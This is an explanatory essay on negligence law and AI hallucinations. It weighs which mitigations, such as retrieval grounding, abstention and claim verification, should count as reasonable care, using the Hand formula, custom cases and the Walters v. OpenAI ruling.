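# Which hallucination mitigations should count as the standard of reasonable care

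## What hallucinations are and what reasonable care asks

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, draft legal briefs and find out about strangers. Sometimes the text is wrong, and its tone gives no sign of the error. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, whether it contradicts the world or a source the model was given. Several techniques make hallucinations rarer, but none eliminates them, and each takes money or time or loses some useful answers. The legal question is which of these techniques a sensible company would have in place by now, so that a company without them has been careless.

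The question matters now mostly because of scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each asked one question a week and one answer in ten thousand contained a damaging falsehood, users would receive 120,000 of them a week. That error rate is made up, but at this volume even a very low rate leaves many people with a grievance, and some of them sue. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, observed in October 2025 that negligence lawsuits against AI developers had begun to multiply while there was still little precedent. It also pointed out that a jury without technical training may have to decide, years later, whether a company chose its safeguards sensibly when the field was very young.

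### Kinds of hallucination

The simplest kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A statement can also be unfaithful to a document that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. Additions are harder to spot than contradictions, because a reader who looks only for conflicts with the source will miss them. In an example from *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination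 in Large Language Models* (2025), the summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has the largest rainforest in Europe, which nothing in the article contradicts. Even a true addition might mislead, since people read a summary as an account of what the document contains.

Another kind of hallucination is the invented source or quotation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US lawsuit over an injury on a flight, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*). One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a volume and page number in a real series of law reports. The court imposed sanctions in 2023, but in 2026 a federal appeals court was still dealing with unverified AI falsehoods in a lawyer's filing.

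The last kind is a true fact attached to the wrong person. Suppose a court convicted one Dr John Marsh of fraud, and a model answering a question about a different Dr John Marsh attributes the conviction to him. Checking that the cited news story exists would not catch the error, because the story is real. The person harmed may never have used the system.

Researchers classify hallucinations differently and sometimes use the same term in different senses. *Intrinsic* hallucinations contradict the material given to the model. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), *extrinsic* hallucinations add content that a reader cannot verify against the source, whereas Kalai and colleagues use the word for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) instead distinguishes *factuality* (agreement with the world) from *faithfulness*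 (agreement with the prompt). Some researchers would exclude factuality from the definition of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes this position because judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas it defines hallucination as only a failure to match the evidence the model was supposed to use.

The definitions matter because they determine what the tests measure. RAGTruth, one of the datasets that paper uses, marks the unsupported words in answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. A good score on it is decent evidence that a model summarizes documents accurately, but poor evidence that it gets facts such as birthdays right without them. So a company that cites a low hallucination rate as proof of reasonable care has to show that the test covered the kind of error that caused the harm.

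### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, split into tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. When someone later asks a question, the model assigns probabilities in the same way, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

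Developers don't enter facts into a language model by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models develop their own strategies during training, and that these are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word. The basic process of generating text doesn't look anything up unless someone adds a step for it. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the aim of training, which is to produce coherent and fitting text. The training text contains errors and fiction along with facts, and the model has no explicit mechanism for telling them apart.

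Training text also contains much more evidence about how to write fluently than about many individual facts. Spelling, grammar and date formats recur millions of times. A private person's birthday may appear once or never, and no pattern in other people's birthdays would reveal it. The three DeepSeek answers are consistent with this, since all were possible calendar dates in the format the question had specified.

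Kalai and colleagues turned the intuition into a mathematical bound. They consider a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors drawn at random, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can do this by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. The paper proves that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it mis-sorts, minus two corrections. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Where facts follow no pattern, sorting is close to guesswork, so the bound implies a high rate of generated errors. A related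 result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a newly trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if every sentence in that text was true.

This does not prove that hallucinations are unavoidable, because a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors of this sort. The bound applies to the *base model*, which is what the first stage of training produces. Developers then tune it further, and the tuned models still guess, partly because the usual tests reward guessing. A company can fairly argue that a base model without further tuning will produce some falsehoods, but the same mathematics does not show that the company could have done nothing to prevent a particular one.

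Restrepo and colleagues argue, more boldly, that fabrication is partly deterministic and that output flips from sound to false at a step that can be calculated. Their model is deliberately simplified to a single component, of which real systems contain many, and they chose the numbers for the legal-brief scenario themselves. It illustrates how such a flip could happen but does not measure a working product. Their practical warning is sound even without the model. A long run of correct paragraphs makes a reader trust the tool, and a reader who spot-checks only the opening will miss a fabrication further down.

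### Negligence, and where this subject sits in it

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In the United States it is mostly judge-made state law, so details vary. Courts have counted from two to five elements, according to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, but the usual four are duty, breach, causation and damage. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* sets out that the person suing has to prove them. In a civil case, that means showing each is more likely true than not.

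The VCU Libraries textbook chapter *Negligence Torts* explains the elements of negligence with the example of a house painter who drops a bucket of paint on the homeowner's car. The painter had a duty to take care around other people's property. He breached it if a reasonable professional painter would have acted differently. His lapse must also have caused the damage, and the damage must be to somebody else. If the bucket had landed on his own car, he would have been just as careless, but the homeowner would have had no claim.

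Duty is seldom the main dispute in hallucination cases. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that modern courts define it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, though a developer might contest it where the victim is remote. Damage can be a real obstacle, because courts readily compensate bodily injury and property damage and recognise defamation, but often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. Someone who loses money because of a false answer may therefore fail in court, however careless the company was.

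To establish causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. A company may argue that the safeguard it left out would not have caught this particular falsehood, so evidence about how well a technique works bears on causation as well as on breach. On remoteness, Choi gives little weight to the argument that the AI system is an independent actor that breaks the causal chain. A developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls remains answerable so long as the general nature of the harm was foreseeable, and it is hard to call invented citations unforeseeable after *Mata*.

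The choice of safeguards bears on breach, which is a defendant's failure to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is the conduct that negligence law expects of a sensible actor in the defendant's position, and a jury ordinarily decides what it requires. The standard is objective, so a developer's ignorance of a commonly used technique is no defence. Following industry custom, meaning what most competent firms in a trade do, counts in a company's favour but is not conclusive, because an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care. But Choi writes that the law would not expect a reasonable developer to build in cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice.

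Most of the argument will be over techniques that fall between those two limits. Such a technique is *mature* if it has repeated evidence of benefit, known side effects, an affordable cost and general availability. Whether a technique meets this test is a question of fact, and the answer changes over time. Courts may also choose a different test. Choi thinks the standard for doctors and lawyers, who breach their duty only by departing from an established custom of their profession, arguably fits AI better while practice is changing so quickly. That standard would give custom much more weight and would protect a firm that followed a respectable minority approach.

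Under either test, the court looks at conduct, so a false answer doesn't decide the case by itself. Fathom makes a comparison with driving at night, which is risky but not in itself negligent, though speeding at night along a winding residential road may well be. To decide whether conduct was negligent, courts consider how likely and how severe the harm was and how burdensome further precautions would have been. Judges have sometimes written this comparison as a formula. If two companies published the same false sentence about the same man, but one had tested its product and installed appropriate safeguards while the other had put a model online without doing either, only the second would have been careless. Data-breach cases already work this way. Plaintiffs typically point to a missing firewall or a known weakness that nobody fixed, because the leak alone would not be enough to show negligence.

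Reasonable care is easy to confuse with strict liability and "actual malice". Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm its activity or product caused, however careful it was. Actual malice, which public officials and public figures must prove in US defamation law, concerns the publisher's state of mind. It means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is false.

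### The main techniques and who may owe the care

Four techniques make up most of what a company could have done beforehand. With *retrieval grounding*, also called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model answers from them. Training for *abstention* makes a model more likely to say it does not know instead of guessing. *Claim verification* splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against evidence. *Named-entity caution* applies stricter rules to statements about an identifiable person or organisation. Companies can also warn users, and can block a specific falsehood after someone reports it.

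Responsibility for these measures may fall on more than one party. Suppose a law firm uses a research tool that a software company built on another company's model. The model's maker is the *developer*, and only it controls the original training, including how that training treats uncertainty. The software company is the *deployer*, which builds a model into a product or service for others. It chooses which documents the tool searches, what checks run before an answer appears, and what information users see on the screen. Choi would apply negligence to the design, testing, deployment and maintenance of AI systems, and also to people who use a finished system carelessly. He adds that a developer has a stronger claim that it could not foresee the harm if someone else has retrained its model and substantially changed its behaviour.

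The lawyer in this example is a professional user, who has a duty to check the tool's output whatever the two companies did. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a reasonably prudent attorney must now understand that these tools can fabricate and must verify their output. They also argue that filing unverified citations is evidence of malpractice when it causes a client concrete harm. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about a neighbour has neither a lawyer's training nor a professional duty to check, so a company that relies on its users to catch errors has a weaker case there than with a tool sold only to law firms.

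## A test for when leaving out a safeguard is careless

The best-known test for whether someone should have taken a precaution comes from a lawsuit over a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it drifted away with five other barges. A tanker's propeller then broke a hole in its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the employee who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless.

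### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand offered the algebra tentatively and discussed the circumstances without putting figures into it. The danger is greater when a storm threatens, or when tugs are constantly moving barges in a crowded harbour, as they were that winter. Against that, he wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and the bargee had to be free to go ashore at times. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. It left open what the owner had to do at night.

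The court also concluded that the missing bargee could not have stopped the barges drifting off even if he had been aboard, because there was no reason to think the tug's men would have listened to him. But he could have found the leak and called for help. The owner therefore recovered in full for the propeller damage and bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

The same distinction matters for hallucinations. P times L is the whole risk, and it is the right thing to compare with a precaution's cost only if the precaution removes the risk entirely. No technique for reducing hallucinations does that, so the comparison should be with the reduction in risk. Since the software runs afresh for every question, the sum is easiest to do per answer:

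B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the chance that an answer contains a harmful falsehood when the technique is not used, and P₁ is the chance when it is. L is the average harm from one such falsehood. B is the technique's total burden per answer, including what users lose by it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company can add a check that costs 0.2 cents per answer and prevents one harmful falsehood in every 100,000 answers. Each such falsehood does $500 of harm. The check therefore prevents 0.5 cents of harm per answer ($500 divided by 100,000), which is more than it costs, so the company should use it.

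Now suppose that without any check the product generates four harmful falsehoods per 100,000 answers, and the total risk is 2 cents per answer. A check that costs 1 cent per answer costs less than the total risk, but if it catches only one falsehood in four, it prevents only 0.5 cents of harm.

Side effects can also reverse the result. If the original 0.2-cent check makes the system withhold one correct answer in 500, and each lost answer was worth $2 to the user, this over-abstention adds 0.4 cents per answer to the burden. The total is then 0.6 cents, and the company may reasonably leave the check out. Delay can reverse the result even if the system withholds nothing. If the check takes one second and users' time is worth $18 an hour, waiting adds 0.5 cents per answer, for a total of 0.7 cents.

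However, the company need not check every answer. Suppose all the harmful falsehoods occur in the 2% of answers that accuse someone of wrongdoing. Checking only those 2,000 answers out of 100,000 still prevents the one $500 harm. Each check then prevents an average of 25 cents of harm, against a burden of 1.1 cents with both side effects included.

| Use of the check (invented figures) | Burden per checked answer | Harm prevented per checked answer | Careless to leave out? |
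|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer, no side effects | 0.2 cents | 0.5 cents | Yes |
| Every answer, some correct answers lost | 0.6 cents | 0.5 cents | No |
| Every answer, one-second delay | 0.7 cents | 0.5 cents | No |
| Accusations only, with both side effects | 1.1 cents | 25 cents | Yes |

So a company that could have checked its riskiest answers cannot excuse itself by proving that checking every answer would cost too much. Hand made the same point about storms and crowded harbours.

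Real figures are harder to find. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the burden is often undefined for AI. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, the doctor cannot verify its findings. Courts may then rely on hindsight and infer from the accident that somebody skipped a precaution. The argument is weaker for most hallucinations, because a person or a program can look up whether a court decision exists, and a company can measure how long that takes and what it costs. L is harder to estimate because nobody has a reliable price for a damaged reputation. Htin suggests that incident databases and insurers could supply some of the missing data, since an insurer that charges more for an unprotected product is in effect estimating P times L.

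A jury may also refuse to accept harm to a stranger's reputation to save other people a second of their time, whatever the result of the calculation. Htin acknowledges that some scholars prefer theories of negligence that don't rest on economics. The formula is most useful for making each side state how much harm a technique prevents and what burden it would impose, and for exposing arguments that mention only one of the two.

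### What custom proves

Because the numbers are uncertain, courts also look at what other firms do. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects US courts to build a standard from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and after-the-fact assessments, since no single federal standard exists. She warns that a policy a company wrote to show its commitment to best practice can become evidence of a standard it failed to meet.

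In the classic case on custom, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs towing coal barges passed a sheltered anchorage on the Delaware coast in March 1928, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and other tows that had received the morning forecast had taken shelter. The two tugs had only their masters' own radios, which were not working. The trade had not generally adopted radios, but the court still held the tugs liable. Hand (1932) wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required.

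That sentence is broader than the case needed. Hand had no settled custom to override, because one towing line supplied radios and the others left the matter to their crews. He could simply say that the firms that had thought the device necessary were right and the others "too slack". He also had good evidence on nearly everything else. A suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable if kept in repair, and one of the masters testified that he would have sought shelter if he had received a forecast like that evening's. A plaintiff who relies on this case against an AI company is in a much better position if a competitor already uses the technique. The broken radios also matter, because a safeguard protects nobody if a company installs it and then neglects it.

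A Washington case went further and overrode an undisputed custom. Barbara Helling had seen two eye specialists for years about her contact lenses before one of them measured the pressure in her eyes. By then she was 32 and had lost most of her sight to glaucoma. Experts for both sides testified that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. In *Helling v. Carey*, Hunter (1974), writing for the state's Supreme Court, held that the doctors were still negligent because the test was simple, inexpensive and harmless. The court did no arithmetic, but its reasoning fits the formula. If the loss of sight is valued at $1 million, a figure invented for illustration, a test that reliably prevents it is worth up to $40 per patient at odds of one in 25,000.

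*Helling* is a weak basis for a general rule, however. The court itself called the case unique, and Choi describes custom as the usual standard for physicians. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, thought it illogical to say that doctors who had taken all the precautions their profession prescribed had failed to exercise reasonable care, and he saw the decision as close to strict liability. He would have imposed liability where a harmless test gives definitive results and early detection prevents irreversible damage. Few hallucination mitigations meet similar conditions. A program that checks claims will sometimes reject true ones, and an instruction to admit uncertainty will suppress some correct answers. A lookup that checks whether a cited case exists is much closer to the eye test in *Helling*.

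English law gives professionals more protection. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient sued over fractures he suffered during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or restraints. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* reports that an expert for the patient called the lack of manual restraint "foolhardy", while others thought the doctor had acted appropriately. MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* adds that restraints were thought capable of increasing the chance of a fracture. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* describes this as the widely accepted test for professional negligence in every field.

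The House of Lords limited the Bolam test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage, and later died. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand, and three said that his symptoms did not call for it. The Lords accepted that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot be logically supported, but expected this to happen very seldom, and the boy's mother lost. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment on the decision, objects that the trial judge had found the five experts' view more logical but felt unable to prefer it. It contrasts an earlier case, *Hucks v Cole*, in which the court found a doctor negligent for not giving penicillin to a patient with infected skin, even though distinguished colleagues said they would have done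 the same. One of the judges wrote that courts must examine a gap in professional practice anxiously, particularly if the risk "can be easily and inexpensively avoided".

These cases come from two legal systems and do not all use the same test, but they follow a pattern. The radio, the eye test and the penicillin were cheap, and the judges saw little harm in them. Restraining a convulsing patient or anaesthetising a small child carried its own dangers, and English judges accepted that professionals could reasonably disagree about whether to do it. If courts treat AI the same way, a company that followed common practice will face the most legal risk for leaving out techniques with few side effects.

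It is unsettled whether AI developers would get the benefit of a professional standard. Choi sees some hope of agreement on good practice, because commercial developers are relatively few and use similar methods. But he cites the US government's AI risk framework, according to which there is little consensus on how to measure the relevant qualities. He argues that even under a standard based on custom, experts would have to state in court what the custom is, and developers could still be liable for practices so plainly bad that no expert is needed to condemn them.

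### Judging the design

A jury can examine the care a reporter took over a false newspaper story, but nobody at an AI company wrote the program's false sentence or had a chance to check it before the user saw it. Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, suggests judging the design of the program instead, by analogy with negligently designed products. This approach applies where libel law allows negligence claims, as it often does for private individuals. The plaintiff would point to a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a feasible design that would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost.

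His first example is software that checks whether a quotation is real. If that proved infeasible, he writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, the program could stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals, because readers take the marks to mean that the words are genuine. He also proposes that the program automatically recheck accusations. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT for law professors convicted of crimes, and it replied that a real professor had faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, it apologised and withdrew the claim. He reasons that if the program could find the error when prompted, the company could have made it check again before answering. One exchange with an old model is weak evidence, since a model may also withdraw a true statement under questioning, but a company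 could test the design he proposes.

The Volokh Conspiracy post accepts that such claims might fail if the alternative is technically infeasible or would make the product much less useful. It also treats the company's deliberations as evidence. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed many kinds of harmful output, but Volokh found no reference in it to libel, defamation or reputation. A company that tested a safeguard and rejected it for stated reasons is easier to defend than one that never considered the danger. In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he extends the theory beyond reputation, applying it to a made-up quotation attributed to a reputable medical source.

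Plaintiffs already argue this way in other chatbot cases. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* describes suits alleging that firmly refusing self-harm content would have been a safer design. Courts have rarely tested the theory on false statements about people, because most of the AI defamation suits surveyed in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* were dismissed or quietly settled.

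Whether a plaintiff alleges negligence or a design defect matters less than one might expect. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that an influential 1998 restatement of US product liability law moved design claims to a comparison of risk and utility, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Choi still prefers negligence claims. He wants courts to scrutinise the people who build and maintain AI systems, and worries that calling the system a defective product lets its makers release it and disown what follows. It is also unclear whether something that teams of engineers manage continuously is a "product". Supporters of strict liability say that it forces developers to use what they know about preventing harm. Choi replies that it merely penalises developers who don't know how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

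Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence for a different reason. The same model can act as a speaker, a tool or an agent in many fields, and negligence is general enough to cover all of these roles. It also takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to people other than the developer, which supports counting the answers users lose to a safeguard as part of its burden. But where a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong, or clearly defeats legitimate expectations of safe performance, he would change the law to let the plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. If courts agreed, some victims of hallucinations might no longer need to identify the missing safeguard, and the company would have a strong reason to present evidence of the safeguards it had.

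Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This is a problem for the test because the best figures for P₀ and P₁ are likely to come from companies' own measurements. He concludes that regulation in advance is urgently needed. Dickinson (2026) argues instead, in *Law Proofing the Future*, that general principles of common law can already deal with AI and that statutes aimed at a new technology tend to entrench the largest firms.

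### Objections

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh raises several objections to his own theory. Juries without technical training may be poor at telling strong expert evidence from weak, and may decide that even the best possible design was unreasonable because it let some falsehoods through. Litigation is also expensive, even for the winner. He replies that the same is true of other industries, and courts have generally allowed design claims against them. That shows the problem is familiar, but it doesn't make juries better at judging designs. The per-answer comparison may help a little, since it directs attention to all of a product's answers rather than the one that did the damage.

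The objection about useful design is harder to answer. A company that fears a hostile jury may restrict anything its model writes about real people, and the public would lose accurate information along with the false. New competitors may also be unable to afford the lawyers and insurance that large companies can. The test counts lost answers as a burden, but a company does not know how a jury will weigh them, so the cautious course is to block too much.

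In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers a related argument for immunity, that AI output could be treated as a first step in research, like a tip to the police, which the recipient is expected to investigate. He doubts that people use it that way. A patient who reads an invented malpractice finding about a doctor will probably just choose another, and enough such decisions could ruin the first doctor's practice. He expects the problem to grow as models become more reliable, because users will have less reason to check.

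A Jotwell review of Volokh's article suggests that the greater danger is too little liability. Someone who learns that a chatbot defames them often cannot tell who has seen the answer, and so will struggle to prove that it harmed them. The reviewer also thinks Congress may well protect the industry, as it protected internet platforms in the 1990s.

The last objection is free speech. An essay in Lawfare argues that a company's choices of training data and safeguards shape what its model writes, much as a publisher's choices shape a publication. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) takes the opposite view. The dispute may matter less for false statements of fact, because the US Supreme Court permitted some negligence claims over defamation in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). But The Volokh Conspiracy points out that *Gertz* was about individual news stories. A reporter can check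 a story with extra care and usually knows whether its subject is a public figure. An AI system probably can't reliably tell whether someone is a public figure, so precautions meant for private people could also soften what it writes about politicians.

Courts may try to avoid the free-speech objection by separating design from content. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the social media addiction cases foreshadow for AI tort litigation* reports that a court did so in a case against Meta. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that "product design" suits can become a way of regulating speech, and recommends that courts set a high bar. Design and content are hard to separate for hallucinations because the defect is in what the model writes. But the objection is much stronger against some safeguards than others. Requiring a model to verify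 quotations would remove little that anyone has an interest in protecting, while banning it from discussing criminal convictions would suppress many true statements.

### Five questions for any technique

A plaintiff who says that a company should have used a particular technique ought to be able to answer five questions about it.

1. **Does it work outside the laboratory?** The reduction in risk has to hold for the questions that people actually put to the product. A large improvement on trivia questions is weak evidence about legal research.

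2. **What does it cost?** The cost includes computing, engineering work and delay. The company should estimate it for the answers where the technique would do most good, as well as for every answer.

3. **What does it break?** A safeguard may withhold correct answers, weaken true statements or introduce errors of its own. These losses belong in the burden even when they fall on users and never appear in the company's accounts.

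4. **Could this firm have had it?** What matters is what was available to the firm when the harm occurred. A competitor's successful use is good evidence, and a single research paper is not. A deployer that cannot retrain another company's model may still be able to check its answers.

5. **Was this harm the kind it prevents?** The bargee could have saved the *Anna C* from sinking but not from drifting away. In the same way, checking that a news story exists does nothing for a person whom the model has confused with the story's real subject.

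## What courts have accepted as reasonable care so far

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement. He lost in May 2025. He had not named any technique that OpenAI should have used, so the Georgia court did not consider what one would cost or whether it would have worked. Since then, one Chinese court has cleared a company partly because it used retrieval grounding, and another has held a company liable for a false answer about a lawyer. Courts in Germany and the United States have also ruled on claims against Google, but they did not decide how careful the company had been.

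### The facts of *Walters v. OpenAI*

The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had sued the attorney general of Washington State. On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the group's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and received an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the group's treasurer. On the next attempt, it named Mark Walters as the defendant.

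Walters had never been the treasurer, and nobody had sued him. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) reports that ChatGPT also supplied the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist. Riehl looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, told Riehl the story was made up. Riehl took about an hour and a half to establish that the claims were false, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

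Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a jury because she saw no factual dispute that needed one. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* sets out her three grounds, any of which would have been enough. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link and OpenAI's notices warned of errors. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had no damages to recover, because he had testified that the answer did him no harm.

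Reasonable care was relevant only to the second ground. Cason held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice, which requires more than a lack of reasonable care. She found no evidence of actual malice or of ordinary negligence.

### The expert evidence

OpenAI relied mostly on its expert, Christopher Jules White, to show that it had taken reasonable care. As OpenAI quotes him, all the major language models then available to the public could hallucinate, and the company had "gone to great lengths" to reduce the problem. To do so, he said, OpenAI had trained its models on enormous amounts of data and then tuned them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer adjusts a model using people's judgements of its answers. He thought it nearly impossible to predict and prevent every hallucination.

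White also gave evidence that OpenAI could not monitor whether each answer was accurate, because ChatGPT responds almost at once and the meaning of a prompt depends on its context. He added that any attempt to intervene in real time would undercut the main benefit of such a model, which is that it produces new text in seconds.

The evidence on mitigation is limited. Neither method lets a model look up information, and OpenAI's brief gives no figures for how much either one reduced errors, so a court could not have applied the Hand formula to them.

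White's remark about intervening in real time covers both human review and automatic checks, even a check limited to accusations, but it is more convincing for human review. OpenAI obviously could not have employed people to read every answer before users saw it. An automatic check is harder to rule out. ChatGPT had accused a named man of a crime and given a case number, and Riehl found the mismatch by looking the number up, which a program could in principle do too. The version Riehl used had no internet connection, so Walters would have needed an expert to show that OpenAI could have built such a check in 2023. Whether White's claim is still true of newer systems is a separate question.

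A simpler change might have been enough. ChatGPT first told Riehl, correctly, that it could not open the link, and it invented the lawsuit only after he entered the same link again. If it had repeated its first answer, it would not have mentioned Walters. Walters offered no evidence on whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT do this reliably. Proving that would have taken many trials, because ChatGPT did not repeat the error when Walters and Riehl entered the same prompts the next day.

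### Why Walters lost on negligence

Walters had no expert of his own and relied instead on OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT made things up. His brief argued that negligence is normally a question for the jury and said that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI's motion had a section on that point. He quoted the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth, and compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by admitting it may not be true. At the hearing, ABA Journal reports, his lawyer argued that a prudent man would not unleash a system that makes up random false statements about other people.

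Cason rejected the argument. In passages quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, she reasoned that it would amount to strict liability, because any developer that ran a language model would be liable for its mistakes, however much care it took. Walters needed evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed. Georgia law measures reasonableness by the skill and experience normal in the profession, which a plaintiff usually needs an expert to prove.

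Five months before the ruling, a group from New York University's law school had described what such evidence might look like. Their brief, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), supported neither side. They agreed with OpenAI that knowing about the general risk could not be enough to prove negligence, because then every release of a language model would be negligent. But they did not want the company to escape all liability. They proposed that a plaintiff identify a specific failure at one of two stages.

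The first stage is before release, when the developer chooses the training data and tunes the model. Here Musser and colleagues, like Volokh, would look for a reasonable alternative design. Under a Georgia precedent, the alternative must have been technologically feasible and "a marketable reality" when the product was designed. They thought a plaintiff would have a plausible case if the developer left out a measure that had become an industry norm.

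Musser and colleagues compared the company's role in the second stage, after release, with that of an employer who supervises staff. The company can alter users' prompts to reduce the chance of a harmful answer, filter what the model writes, or block claims about a particular person. OpenAI had apparently blocked claims about several people, including an Australian mayor who complained about false statements, which is useful evidence that this measure is feasible. But it would have helped Walters very little, because he had never complained to OpenAI before he sued, so the company had no reason to block anything about him. Musser and colleagues also doubted whether OpenAI could have prevented the answer with the methods of the time.

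### Why the standard is still undecided

Thyagarajan's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the order as holding that OpenAI "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT". The judge based this finding on the company's industry-leading efforts to reduce hallucinations and its repeated warnings to users. Dori, a technology lawyer, also reports that the judge relied on evidence that OpenAI leads the industry in trying to avoid such errors.

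Both reasons depend on testimony that nobody contradicted. If OpenAI had done half as much, the judge would still have had no evidence that a reasonable publisher would do more. Other companies therefore cannot tell from these reasons whether training and warnings would be enough against a plaintiff with a competent expert, or how far they can fall behind the industry leader before they are negligent.

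Benesch, a US law firm, concludes that the court was unwilling to penalise a company for a problem it was actively trying to solve. That fairly describes the result, but it would make a poor rule, because a company can spend heavily on training and still leave out a cheap check that would have caught the error.

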